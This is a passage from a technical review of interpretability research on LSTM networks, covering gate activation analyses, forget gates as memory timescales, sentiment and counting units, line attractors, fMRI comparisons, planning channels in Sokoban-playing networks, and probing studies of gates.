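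*Gate Activation Signal Analysis for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Chung and Lee, 2017) avoids the problem of boundaries in the input. Wang, Chung and Lee trained a 32-unit LSTM only to reproduce the sound features it received, without phoneme labels. They averaged each kind of gate over the units and marked a boundary wherever the average rose most sharply, provided the rise passed a threshold. They scored the result with the R-value, which penalises guessing too many boundaries, and reported the best threshold for each gate.

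| Signal | R-value |
|---|---|
| Forget gates | 79.15 |
| Input gates | 70.75 |
| Output gates | 61.97 |
| A guess every 80 milliseconds | 62.17 |

The forget gates tracked the boundaries well, but the output gates did no better than guessing at regular intervals. The input gates' score may slightly understate how well they track boundaries, because the test counted only rises and would miss a boundary marked by a fall in the input average. Such falls could occur because, in the example that Wang and colleagues plotted, the input average moved roughly opposite to the average of a related network's gates, and that network's average resembled the LSTM's forget average.

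Both speech studies show that gate activity follows the structure of the signal, but not what happened to the contents of any particular cell, because layers that retain very different amounts can have the same average gate value. Suppose the average forget value is 0.5 for ten steps. If half the units stay at 1 and half at 0, the units at 1 keep everything. If every unit stays at 0.5, every unit loses 99.9% of what it held. The average also gives equal weight to units whose cells are empty, where the forget gate has nothing to keep or erase.

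Wang and colleagues partly answered this objection by plotting eight units separately, which showed similar changes around the boundaries. In other networks, gate values vary widely. *Sparse Delta Memory* (2026) reports gate statistics for a large recurrent model with a different design, in which the mean forget value settles at about 0.95 while the minimum stays near 0. The mean alone hides the fact that the model completely clears some of its memory slots.

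In *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018) studied a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each word, they combined the units of each kind of gate into one number by computing the length of the gate vector. They did the same for the gate's saliency, which is how fast the score of the network's decision changes as the gate value changes. In one example, the premise was "A kid is playing in the garden", and the second sentence added that the kid was having fun "with her family". The network correctly answered "neither", and the saliency was concentrated on those three words.

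The saliency tended to be similar for the forget, input and output gates, and Ghaeini and colleagues suggest reading the three together to find the important words. This is reasonable, but it means the method doesn't distinguish the gates' roles. The similarity comes partly from the equations. A forget gate's saliency is the score's sensitivity to the new cell value, multiplied by the old cell value, and an input gate's is the same sensitivity multiplied by the candidate value. When the decision depends heavily on the cell, both saliencies can be large, whether the gates are open or shut.

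### Forget gates as decay rates

An alternative is to give up on "open" and "closed" and describe each unit by how long it remembers. Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, start from a unit that receives no further input and whose gates and candidate ignore the hidden state. Its forget gate then stays at σ(b), where b is the gate's bias, and its cell value shrinks by the same factor at every step. The time it takes to shrink to 1/e, or about 37%, is

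```
T = −1 / ln f = 1 / ln(1 + e⁻ᵇ)
```

Mahto and colleagues calculated the timescale of each unit in a three-layer LSTM by putting the unit's average forget value over a set of test text into the first formula. The LSTM was trained on the Penn Treebank, a corpus of about a million words of English. More than 90% of the units had timescales below 10 words. A timescale of 10 words corresponds to an average forget value of about 0.905, so fewer than a tenth of the units had an average above that.

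These rates seem to fit the language. The information one word gives about another falls with distance, but more slowly than any single exponential decay. A layer can approximate this slow fall if its units decay at many different rates. Mahto and colleagues calculated that it would need many short timescales and a few very long ones, and the trained network's timescales roughly matched that mix. As a control, they trained the same network on artificial text in which each word depended only on the one before. Its timescales clustered around half a step, which means an average forget value of about 0.14. The network had learned to drop older words almost at once because they were no use in this text.

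Mahto and colleagues also set the timescales in advance, by fixing the biases of the forget and input gates in the first two layers and training everything else. After training, the measured timescales in the second layer closely followed the assigned ones. Perplexity on the Penn Treebank fell from 61.4 to 59.7, with the largest gains on rare words. They then silenced the second layer's units in groups of 50. Removing units with timescales of 20 to 300 words most harmed predictions of rare words, while removing the fastest units most harmed predictions of the most common words. This is good evidence that a decay rate is a useful description of a unit, since rates chosen before training predicted which words the units would matter for.

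Designers still treat the forget gate this way. *Learning volatility-adaptive forgetting via GARCH-modulated LSTM for stock price forecasting* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) divides the forget gate's value by 1 + *v*, where *v* measures market turbulence from 0 to 1. At maximum turbulence, no forget gate can exceed 0.5, so every unit loses at least half of its old value each day.

A decay rate estimated from a forget gate's average value can hide abrupt switching. For example, one unit's forget gate might be at 1 for 19 words and at 0 on the twentieth, which closely matches the textbook account. Another's might always be at 0.95, so that its stored value leaks away gradually. Both gates average 0.95, which gives an estimated timescale of 19.5 words. After ten words, the first unit still has all of its stored value and the second has 60%. After the twentieth, the first has nothing and the second has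 36%.

Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, measured how long units depend on earlier text by changing that text instead of inspecting the gates. They used the language model that Lakretz and colleagues had studied, which has two layers of 650 units, and 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina* with ", and" in the middle. The network processed the second half of each sentence after its real first half, and again after each of 30 unrelated segments. Since the second half was the same every time, any difference in a unit's activation came from the earlier words. A unit's timescale was roughly the number of words it took for this difference to halve.

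About 70% of the units in the second layer had timescales under three words, and about 13% had timescales over seven, which agrees with the picture of mostly short memories and a few long ones. But when a full stop separated the two parts instead of ", and", most units had timescales near zero. At the end of a sentence, they dropped most of what they held rather than just losing it gradually at a fixed rate.

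This is what the name "forget gate" suggests, but Chien and colleagues measured the units' activity, not the gates, and the network could also have cleared a value by writing its opposite through the input gate. The test also depends on where the text breaks. Two units that carry grammatical number had timescales of only about three words, which seems short for units that have to connect a subject to a distant verb. This may be because the words after ", and" often introduce a new subject, so a unit that tracks the current subject should discard the old one there.

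### Whether the old value survived

Even a complete record of a unit's forget values doesn't settle whether its old value survived, because the input path changes the cell too.

Karpathy and colleagues found some forget gates that were almost always above 0.9. They describe the units with these gates as "nearly perfect integrators", which is a more accurate term than "memories" because an integrator adds up its inputs. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and its forget gate stays at 1. If the input path adds 0.5 at one word and 0.3 at the next, the cell holds 0.8. It would also hold 0.8 after additions of 1.0 and −0.2, so the separate inputs can't be recovered from the total even though the forget gate has removed nothing.

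Conversely, information can survive in a cell even when the forget value is low. Suppose the quotation cell holds 1 and its forget gate stays at 0.9. The cell will remain at 1 for all 230 characters if the input path adds 0.1 each time. If the input path adds 0.1 only because the hidden state still indicates an open quotation, the network is renewing the memory at each step, and the information survives. If it would add 0.1 in any case, a cell that started at 0 would also climb towards 1. After 22 characters the two cells would differ by only 0.1, and the cell's value would no longer show whether a quotation had been open.

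The formula for T gives 9.5 steps in both cases because it leaves out any route through the hidden state. Swapping the earlier text, as Chien and colleagues did, would distinguish the two cases, because the resulting difference would persist in the first and fade in the second.

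## What do the cell and hidden vectors represent?

A cell's gates don't show what its value represents, even when the old value survives. To find out, researchers have observed single units, probed whole vectors, and overwritten stored values to see how the output changes. In some trained LSTMs, a single unit tracks one recognisable property of the text. In others, a property is detectable only in the pattern across a whole layer. Even the best-known single unit is not the only one that tracks its property.

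### Units that track something recognisable

Karpathy and colleagues found interpretable cells in 2015 by colouring each character of a text according to the value of tanh(c) for one cell. In the network trained on *War and Peace*, one cell started each line at a high value and fell slowly until the next line break. In the network trained on Linux source code, some cells switched on inside comments and strings or inside the parentheses after an "if", and one grew stronger as the indentation deepened.

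The line-length cell is useful because the novel's lines break about every 70 characters. Suppose a line break writes 1 into the cell and the forget gate then stays at 0.97. The cell falls to 0.34 after 35 characters and to 0.12 after 70. In a cell that remembers an open quotation, this leak would be a fault, but here the leak is the content, because the value shows how far along the line the text has got. (The cell could also count down by adding small negative candidates. Its value alone doesn't distinguish the two.)

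The quotation cell tracked one quotation for about 230 characters, although training passed errors back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells learn from shorter passages and then generalise to longer ones. This is plausible because the rule, to hold the value until the closing mark, is the same at character 50 as at character 200.

These cells are hand-picked examples, and colouring the text shows only that their values correlate with quotations or indentation. Closing braces in the Linux code provide separate evidence that the networks use long-range information. Karpathy and colleagues compared how well the LSTM and a statistical model that sees only the last 20 characters predict these braces. When the matching opening brace was within 20 characters, the LSTM was only slightly better. Its advantage grew for distances up to about 60 characters and then slowly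 shrank. So the network carries information about open braces well past 20 characters, but the comparison doesn't identify which cells carry it.

Two years later, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) reported a more famous single unit in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a one-layer network of 4,096 units to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, of 82 million Amazon reviews without sentiment labels. The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which the current input also changes how the previous hidden state feeds into the gates and candidates. They then ran labelled reviews through the network and gave the final cell state to a simple linear classifier, and one unit stood out. A threshold on this unit alone separated positive from negative IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

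The small gap shows that the other units add little to the sentiment unit, but they could still duplicate its information. The gap therefore doesn't establish that nearly all of the network's information about sentiment was in this one number, as Radford and colleagues took it to suggest.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked this by training classifiers with and without the unit on four sets of reviews. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

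| Units given to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Leaving out the sentiment unit makes almost no difference. Most of the 1,000 classifiers trained on the Treebank with 100 randomly chosen units each also did better than the sentiment unit alone, so much of the information about sentiment is available elsewhere in the cell state.

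However, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier's inputs, not from the language model itself. Their study therefore shows where sentiment can be read, but not whether the model relies on the unit when it predicts text. In another experiment, Radford and colleagues held the unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. The reviews were mostly positive at +1 and mostly negative at −1. Some of the negative reviews contained positive sentences, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The unit therefore affects what the network writes, though it is far from the only place where sentiment is stored.

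When Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the network, a strong sentiment unit appeared again, but with the opposite sign. The same thing had happened in a replication by Nvidia. This fits the earlier result that a unit's sign is arbitrary.

"Sentiment" is also too broad a label for what the final cell state holds, which seems to be the tone of the most recent text more than the sentiment of the whole review. Donnelly and Roegiest added the single word "Wonderful" to the end of every test review. On the Treebank, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 52.2%, close to guessing. Adding "Terrible" instead lowered it to 72.2%. A classifier that used the average of the cell states over the whole review stayed at about 89% in both cases. IMDB reviews are roughly ten times as long, and one added word lowered accuracy there only slightly, but ten lowered it to 50.3%. These classifiers used all the units, so the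 result concerns the whole cell state.

To explain why a single unit carries so much, Radford and colleagues suggest that the gates may favour storing a property in one coordinate because they multiply coordinate by coordinate. Later research on large language models is compatible with this. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2023) reports that a single direction in a model's activations mostly captures sentiment and has a causal effect on the output. Unlike a single unit, a direction can mix any number of coordinates. But large language models differ from a 2017 LSTM in so many ways that this contrast is weak evidence about gates.

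### Counting

We can work out from the equations how an LSTM cell could store a count, then check whether a trained network does so. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) describe the counting mechanism in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*. If a unit's forget and input gates are both at 1, its cell update becomes cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + gₜ, so a candidate gₜ of +1 adds one to the count and a candidate of −1 subtracts one. Closing only the input gate leaves the count unchanged, and closing both gates resets it to 0.

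The standard exercise is to recognise strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Here is the counter on "aaabbb", with the output gate open throughout.

| Input | a | a | a | b | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget and input gates | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Candidate | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Cell value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden value | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.995 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0 |

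The gate values are the same at every step, so a plot of them would show only flat lines. All the information is in the candidate and the cell.

Because tanh flattens large values, the hidden value is exactly 1 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic for every count of 10 or more. The rest of the network can easily detect whether the count is zero, which is all this task needs, but it can't reliably compare two large counts held in different cells.

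A gated recurrent unit, or GRU, can't count this way. It is a simpler gated network with one state vector and no separate cell, and it updates that vector by

```
hₜ = zₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) ⊙ h̃ₜ
```

where z is a gate and h̃ is a candidate between −1 and 1. A single gate sets both how much of the old value to keep and how much of the new one to write, and the two shares add up to 1. The result is a weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1, so it can never reach 2. The GRU can keep its old value or replace it, but it has no setting that keeps all of the old value and adds all of the new one. An LSTM loses its counter for the same reason if its designer ties the input gate to 1 − f.

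A GRU could try to fit a count into its limited range, for example by halving a value at each a. Weiss and colleagues point out that it would then need a second unit to count down, because it has no operation that doubles a value. It would also have to hold its gates at exact intermediate values, which is harder to learn than pushing them to 0 or 1. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that GRUs with finite precision are exactly as powerful as deterministic finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states and therefore a limit on how high they can count. (An LSTM on a real computer has a limit too, but it is remote. With 32-bit numbers, adding 1 stops changing the cell at about 16.8 million.)

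Weiss and colleagues then trained small networks, with ten units each, on strings of up to 100 a's and 100 b's. The LSTM gave correct answers up to 256 of each. The GRU made mistakes even within its training range, where it also accepted strings with one b too many from 39 a's upwards. For a harder task with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, they trained the networks on up to 50 of each, and the LSTM worked up to 100. Its activations showed two cells counting. On random test strings for the two tasks, the LSTM scored 100% and 98.6%, and the GRU scored about 87% on both.

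The learned counter is not exact. On strings with more than 256 a's, the LSTM began to reject correct strings and to accept strings with one extra b. Weiss and colleagues attribute this to gates that are not quite fully open. If each a adds 0.99 and each b removes only 0.98, the cell holds 0.01 after one pair and 1 after a hundred, so the LSTM would accept one more b.

Weiss and colleagues used artificial strings, so their results don't show how much an LSTM trained on ordinary text needs to count. They mention one practical case, sentences with brackets marking their grammatical structure, and note that researchers working with such data had reported using LSTMs and not GRUs.

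### Content spread over many units

In many LSTMs, plots of single units are nearly unreadable. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) started from this problem in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained networks to label reviews as positive or negative, then studied each network's whole state vector as a point moving through space while the network reads. Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews.

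The state used only a small part of the available space. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of its variation over 1,000 test reviews, whereas an untrained network's state varied in many more. The state started each review near the middle and drifted towards one end for positive reviews and the other for negative ones. Words such as "amazing" or "horrible" moved it noticeably, and neutral words hardly did.

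Maheswaranathan and colleagues investigated why the state stays where the words have pushed it by searching for fixed points, which are states that barely change when the network updates without input. They found about 500, lying along a nearly one-dimensional curve called a line attractor. The state returns to the curve after being pushed off it, but stays in its new position when pushed along it. That position represents the running balance of positive and negative words.

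They also measured how slowly a displacement along the groove fades. Near each fixed point, they replaced the network's update with a linear approximation and found the directions in which a small displacement shrinks to a constant fraction λ of its size at each word. The time constant is −1/ln λ, the same formula that converts a constant forget value into a timescale. The slowest direction had a time constant of around 1,000 words, and the next two had around 100. Over an average Yelp review, about 175 words, a displacement keeps 84% of its size if its time constant is 1,000 and 17% if it is 100.

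A groove can run at an angle to every unit's axis, so that moving along it changes every unit. Suppose three units store position s as the values 0.5s, −0.3s and 0.4s. If the word "delicious" raises s by 1, all three values change. We can read s from any one of the units, so deleting one still leaves two that store it. If the sentiment information in the Amazon network is partly arranged like this, that would explain why 100 random units did so well there. However, that network had a different task, and nobody has shown that it contains a line attractor.

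On three sets of reviews, the same mechanism appeared in GRUs and, with some exceptions, in plain recurrent networks, so a network can hold a slowly changing balance of evidence without gates. In an LSTM, the time constant describes the whole update, including the path through the hidden state, which a timescale based on the forget gate omits.

The line attractor doesn't explain everything these networks do. The linear approximation is off by about 10% at each word, and the errors build up, so running it for a whole review gives much worse classifications than the real network. Adding up positive and negative words also ignores their order, as a bag-of-words classifier does. On IMDB, such a classifier did better than the LSTM, at 88.5% against 86.9%. On Yelp, the LSTM did better, at 95.1% against 93.4%, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that this was due to an unidentified mechanism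 for handling phrases like "not bad".

*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) looked for such a mechanism in a GRU trained on an artificial task, in which "extremely" strengthens the sentiment of the next word and "not" reverses the sentiment of the next four. The network had a line attractor, plus other directions that decay quickly and carry the temporary effect of "extremely" or "not". One state vector can therefore hold both a long-lasting total and short-lived information about how the next few words should change it.

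A line suits a task with one scale from bad to good, but other tasks produce other shapes. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) trained LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven types, such as playing music or asking about the weather. In a 20-unit LSTM, five directions accounted for 95% of the variation in the hidden state. As the network read a request, its state moved outwards from zero, and the final states formed seven separate clusters, one per type. The fixed points were arranged differently from those in the sentiment networks, and their number and kind depended on the network's architecture and size.

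The data mattered as well. In a second set of requests, about flights, nearly three quarters of the examples were of one type, and the clusters for rare types were less distinct. The network learns the geometry of the state from a particular task and dataset, so we can't predict it from a diagram of the gates.

### The cell state and the hidden state compared

*Bridging LSTM Architecture and the Neural Dynamics during Reading* (Qian, Qiu and Huang, 2016) compared c with h using existing fMRI scans of eight people reading a chapter of the first *Harry Potter* book. The words appeared one at a time for half a second each, with one scan every four words. Qian and colleagues trained a 50-unit LSTM on the rest of the book to predict the next word, then ran it on the chapter the participants had read. They fitted a linear map from the LSTM's vector at each scan to the recorded brain activity, using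 about 95% of the scans, and tested it on the remainder.

Their score is the cosine similarity between predicted and recorded activity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so two unrelated patterns should score around 0.5.

| Vector used for the prediction | Similarity |
|---|---|
| LSTM cell state | 0.862 |
| Average of the embeddings of all words so far | 0.817 |
| LSTM hidden state | 0.612 |
| Weighted word counts so far | 0.592 |
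| Plain recurrent network, hidden state | 0.508 |
| Random | 0.436 |

The cell state predicted the scans far better than the hidden state did, and Qian and colleagues took its score as support for the "cognitive plausibility" of the LSTM's memory cell. The second row, which averages the embeddings of the words so far, makes that hard to accept. An embedding is a fixed list of numbers that represents a word, and the average has no gates and no information about word order, yet it covers about nine tenths of the distance between the random score and the cell state's score. The remaining lead of 0.045 may have nothing to do with the LSTM's design. It could, for instance, come from the training data, because the LSTM was trained on the same book, while the embeddings came from a public collection.

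A simpler explanation is that the cell state accumulates a slowly changing summary of the text. fMRI measures blood oxygen, which also changes slowly, and Qian and colleagues observed that the activity predicted from the cell looked like a smoothed version of the real activity. The hidden state passes through an output gate that can change at every word, which would make it less smooth. The cell state's score also fell sharply when the LSTM could see only the last four or eight words, which fits this explanation. The word counts scored poorly even though they also accumulate, which is evidence that slowness isn't the whole explanation. But the word-count vector has an entry for every different word, and a chapter of about 5,180 words gives only about 1,300 scans, too few to fit a reliable map from that vector to brain activity.

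Qian and colleagues also trained new LSTMs with one kind of gate fixed at 1. Fixing the input gates made the predictions worse, and fixing the output gates made them much worse. Fixing the forget gates did no harm and even seemed to help. Qian and colleagues suggest that this is because part of a single chapter is a limited stream, which the 1997 design without forget gates could handle. The accumulation explanation also predicts this result. With every forget gate at 1, the cell state is the sum of everything the network has written to it since the start of the text, so it is more like the running average that did so well in the table.

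The experiment therefore suggests that, in this small network, a linear map could use the cell state c as a summary of the text so far, but could get much less of that summary from the hidden state h.

### Plans in a puzzle-playing network

The most detailed recent account of what an LSTM's vectors hold comes from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2025, two research groups studied networks of the same design. Each network has three convolutional LSTM layers and runs through all three layers three times before every move. The state of each layer is a stack of 32 grids, called channels, with one position for each square of the board. Every square therefore has its own 32 cell values in each layer, and the same weights apply at every square. Both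 networks were trained by reinforcement learning, from rewards alone, and neither had a built-in model of how moves change the board.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the cell state contains a plan. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether and from which direction the player would next step onto it, and whether and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. These labels depend on the player's future behaviour, so the researchers could assign them only after the episode ended. Each probe had 160 parameters and used only the cell values at the square in question.

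The probes did far better than comparison probes given the board itself. They hardly improved when they were also given the eight neighbouring squares, which suggests that the network stores the plan for a square at that square. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, the predictions improved over the 15 extra rounds of computation. The decoded plans also changed in sensible ways. In one level, the plan first showed an obvious but impossible route for a box, then a longer one that was possible.

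To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where the player had a short and a long route, and another 200 where a box did. The network normally took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the cell state along the short route, and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table shows success rates in per cent, with the result for random vectors of similar size in brackets.

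| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route | 94.6 (33.7) | 90.1 (29.8) | 98.8 (27.8) |
| Box's route | 56.2 (31.5) | 72.7 (30.9) | 80.6 (4.1) |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between sets, so part of the effect may come from simply disturbing the short route. The probes' vectors still did much better in most cases. The weakest result was for boxes in the first layer.

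*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* interprets the channels of the hidden state directly, without probes. The researchers inspected all 96 channels of their own Sokoban network by hand and labelled 59 as path channels, each of which is active on squares from which a box or the player will later move in a certain direction. Another 16 mark the next move or the positions of objects, and 21 have no clear meaning. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves further ahead, so the network can plan two different pushes across the same square at different times.

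When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute them from the board, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also tried 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the share fell by 41.3%. Overwriting the box channels made the network take a chosen alternative move in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for a probe of the same property. For the player's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers attribute these differences to probes also putting weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. Four more networks, trained separately, developed similar path channels.

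This network's gates fit the usual account less well. The ablation described earlier showed that its forget gates hardly matter. Replacing the cell state carried over from the previous move with its average cut performance by 21.28%, while doing the same to the hidden state left no level solved. The network therefore carries its plan from one move to the next mainly through the hidden state and the recurrent weights, as a plain recurrent network would. This is consistent with the steering results of Bush and colleagues, because changing the cell state also changes the hidden state computed from it. Altering the cell state can therefore be a good way to change the plan, even though the hidden state is the main way the plan is carried between moves.

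The input gate behaves much as its name suggests in at least one situation. Suppose one box must move right across a square now, and another must move down from the same square later. The channel for the immediate move right suppresses the input gate of the channel for the immediate move down. Once the first push is over, that input gate opens, and the representation of the later push passes from the long-range channel to the short-range one.

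The output gate in this version of the network uses tanh instead of the sigmoid, so it ranges from −1 to 1 and can reverse the sign of what the cell holds. When a plan runs into a wall, the output gate produces a strong negative value there, which spreads back along the path and weakens it until another route can replace it. When the researchers forced these values to be positive in a test level, the network planned a route through the wall. The output gate therefore supplies part of the plan as well as exposing what the cell contains. Other components carry such information too. In one first-layer channel, the cell, the hidden state, the candidate, the input gate and the output gate are all active for squares from which a box will later move up.

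## Do the gates themselves encode content?

Some of the Sokoban network's gates encoded parts of its plan, and gates in language models encode content too. In the second layer of the English language model with 650 units per layer, a probe can tell from the forget, input or output gates whether the subject is singular or plural about 86% of the time, compared with 91% for the cell state. This is weak evidence about what the gates are for. The network computes every gate from the current input and the previous hidden state, so much of the information in those is likely to show up in the gates whether or not the network uses it there.

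### Ten probes for one property

Giulianelli and colleagues trained the ten probes described earlier on sentences with five words between the subject and the verb. Each probe had to predict singular or plural at every word, so guessing would score about 50%.

Many of the test sentences contained an attractor, a noun between the subject and the verb that differs from the subject in number, like "car" in "The boys near the car greet the guy". Giulianelli and colleagues tested the probes separately on sentences where the language model gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one and on sentences where it gave the wrong form the higher probability, with at least 50 sentences in each set. The table gives the probes' accuracy, averaged over the words of the sentence.

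| Component | Layer 1, right verb | Layer 1, wrong verb | Layer 2, right verb | Layer 2, wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Cell state | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Forget gates | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Input gates | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Output gates | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

When the model chose the right verb, the second-layer gates scored only three to five points lower than the cell and hidden states. The three kinds of gate also scored within a point of each other in each layer, although they have different functions.

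When the LSTM chose the wrong verb, the number was hard to find anywhere in the network, so it seems to have been lost or never stored properly. Language models can also answer wrongly when they contain the right information but don't use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which a probe of a newer model's final layer recovered the right answer on 74% of the trials that the model itself had answered wrongly, 37 times the chance rate.

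Giulianelli and colleagues tested whether the network represents grammatical number in the same way throughout the sentence. A single probe for all words can't show this, so they trained a separate probe of the second layer's cell state at each position from the subject to the verb, then tested each one at all the other positions. Probes trained on the words between the subject and the verb worked well at one another's positions, but those trained at the subject or the verb worked poorly elsewhere. They concluded that the network has a short-term "surface" representation around the subject and a more stable "deep" one for the words that follow.

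On sentences with the wrong verb, these probes were already less accurate at the subject and the next word, before any attractor appeared. After the attractor, they scored below chance. A probe with no information about number should score about 50%, so if the scores were reliably lower, the probes were probably picking up the number of the attractor, which is always the wrong answer in these sentences. Giulianelli and colleagues instead took the low scores to mean that the network no longer held any information about number.

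The researchers also trained a probe on each component at the word after the attractor and tested it on all the other components. The second layer's hidden and cell states held the clearest information and represented it in similar ways. This similarity follows largely from the equations. The output gate is never negative, so a unit's hidden value always has the same sign as its cell value.

There is no such link between the cell and the gates. The sign flip described earlier turns a unit's stored −1 into +1 but leaves every gate value unchanged. A probe trained on the forget gates might therefore work on one network's cell state and fail on another's, even if the two networks behave identically. So poor transfer between gates and cells doesn't show that they hold different information.

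### What gates inherit

Rearranging the forget gate's equation gives

```
ln( fₜ / (1 − fₜ) ) = W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f
```

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the current input and the previous hidden state, plus a constant. The sigmoid maps different sums to different values, so we could recover the sum from exact gate values.

One consequence is an upper limit on what the gates can contain. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, use the data-processing inequality, which states that applying a function to a vector can't increase the information it holds about anything else. For the forget gates, this means

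```
I(number ; fₜ) ≤ I(number ; xₜ, hₜ₋₁)
```

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The gates can't contain anything about the subject's number that is missing from both xₜ and hₜ₋₁. The inequality doesn't guarantee that they keep any of it, however.

How much information the gates keep from the input and hidden state depends on the weights. In this network, the input and hidden state together have 1,300 values and each kind of gate has 650, so some information may be lost. But singular versus plural is only one distinction, and if it shifts many of the 1,300 values a little, most weight matrices will preserve some trace of it.

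Suppose a hidden value is −0.76 for plural subjects and 0.76 for singular ones, and it reaches a forget gate with a weight of 0.05. If the gate's other inputs add up to zero, the gate will be at 0.49 for plurals and 0.51 for singulars. A probe with a threshold of 0.5 would never make a mistake, yet the unit keeps almost the same share of its old value in both cases. (In a real network, the other inputs vary from word to word, so a probe has to combine many gates.)

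The number would not reach the gates if the weights cancelled it out. This is most likely when the weight matrix has low rank, meaning that its rows are combinations of a few patterns. In the extreme case, every row is a multiple of the same one, and all 650 gates depend on a single weighted sum. If that sum measures whether the current word is a noun, a probe on the gates can recover only that.

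Saturation can also make the number hard to recover from the gate. If the other inputs in the example add up to 8 instead of 0, both gate values are about 0.9997, and they differ by less than 0.00003. That difference would be hard to detect with a probe among larger variations from other causes. Once the sum is above about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds both values to exactly 1.

Experiments with random weights support the idea that information survives this kind of mixing. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) combined pretrained word embeddings into sentence vectors in several ways and trained classifiers to predict whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. Pooling the embeddings directly gave 78.0% accuracy, putting them through a random matrix first gave 81.5%, and an untrained LSTM gave 84.0%. Two trained sentence encoders scored 84.8% and 86.2%. These results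 show that random mixing does little harm. However, the random matrix expanded 300 values to 4,096, whereas gates compress their input, and compression could still lose information.

Training can make some information harder to recover from an LSTM's activations. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018), probes identified words less accurately from every trained LSTM than from untrained ones, although they identified grammatical categories more accurately from the trained ones.

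To test whether the gates' trained weights contribute to the scores of 0.86 and 0.87, researchers could use random weights to compute artificial gates from the trained network's inputs and hidden states, then train a probe on those gates. If the probe also scored 0.86, the gates' learned weights would have added nothing. Giulianelli and colleagues did not run this test. *Before the Choice* (2026) calls for a related baseline in research on language models. It notes that in a deterministic model, the full input already constrains all later activations, so a probe's score needs to be compared with what can be reconstructed from the input.

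The best-scoring component also depends on the property. Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016), in *Analyzing Linguistic Knowledge in Sequential Model of Sentence*, trained 64-unit language models in 16 languages and found almost the opposite ranking. Their probes recovered grammatical properties of the current word, such as its part of speech, best from the input and forget gates and worst from the cell state. They concluded that the gates encode more linguistic knowledge than the cell state does.

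The two rankings are compatible. A word's part of speech depends mostly on the word itself, which the gates receive directly, while the cell mixes it with what remains of earlier words. The grammatical number of a subject several words back has to come from memory. Pimentel and colleagues provide some support for the claim about part of speech. They found more information about it in BERT, a transformer that uses the whole sentence, than in a control based on the word alone in only five of eleven languages.

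Gates may also carry information about words because their function depends on it. *Learning Natural Language Inference with LSTM* (2015) reports that input gates generally had lower values at prepositions and articles than at more important words. A gate whose values differ in this way has to reflect what kind of word the network is processing. So finding content in a gate is consistent with the usual account, in which the gate controls what the cell takes in.

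### What a good probe score leaves open

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used the random-label check described earlier to measure how much probes memorise. They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. In the real task, the probe predicted each word's part of speech from 45 options. In the control task, it predicted a label that had been randomly assigned to each word in the vocabulary from the same 45. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, shown here in per cent.

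| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
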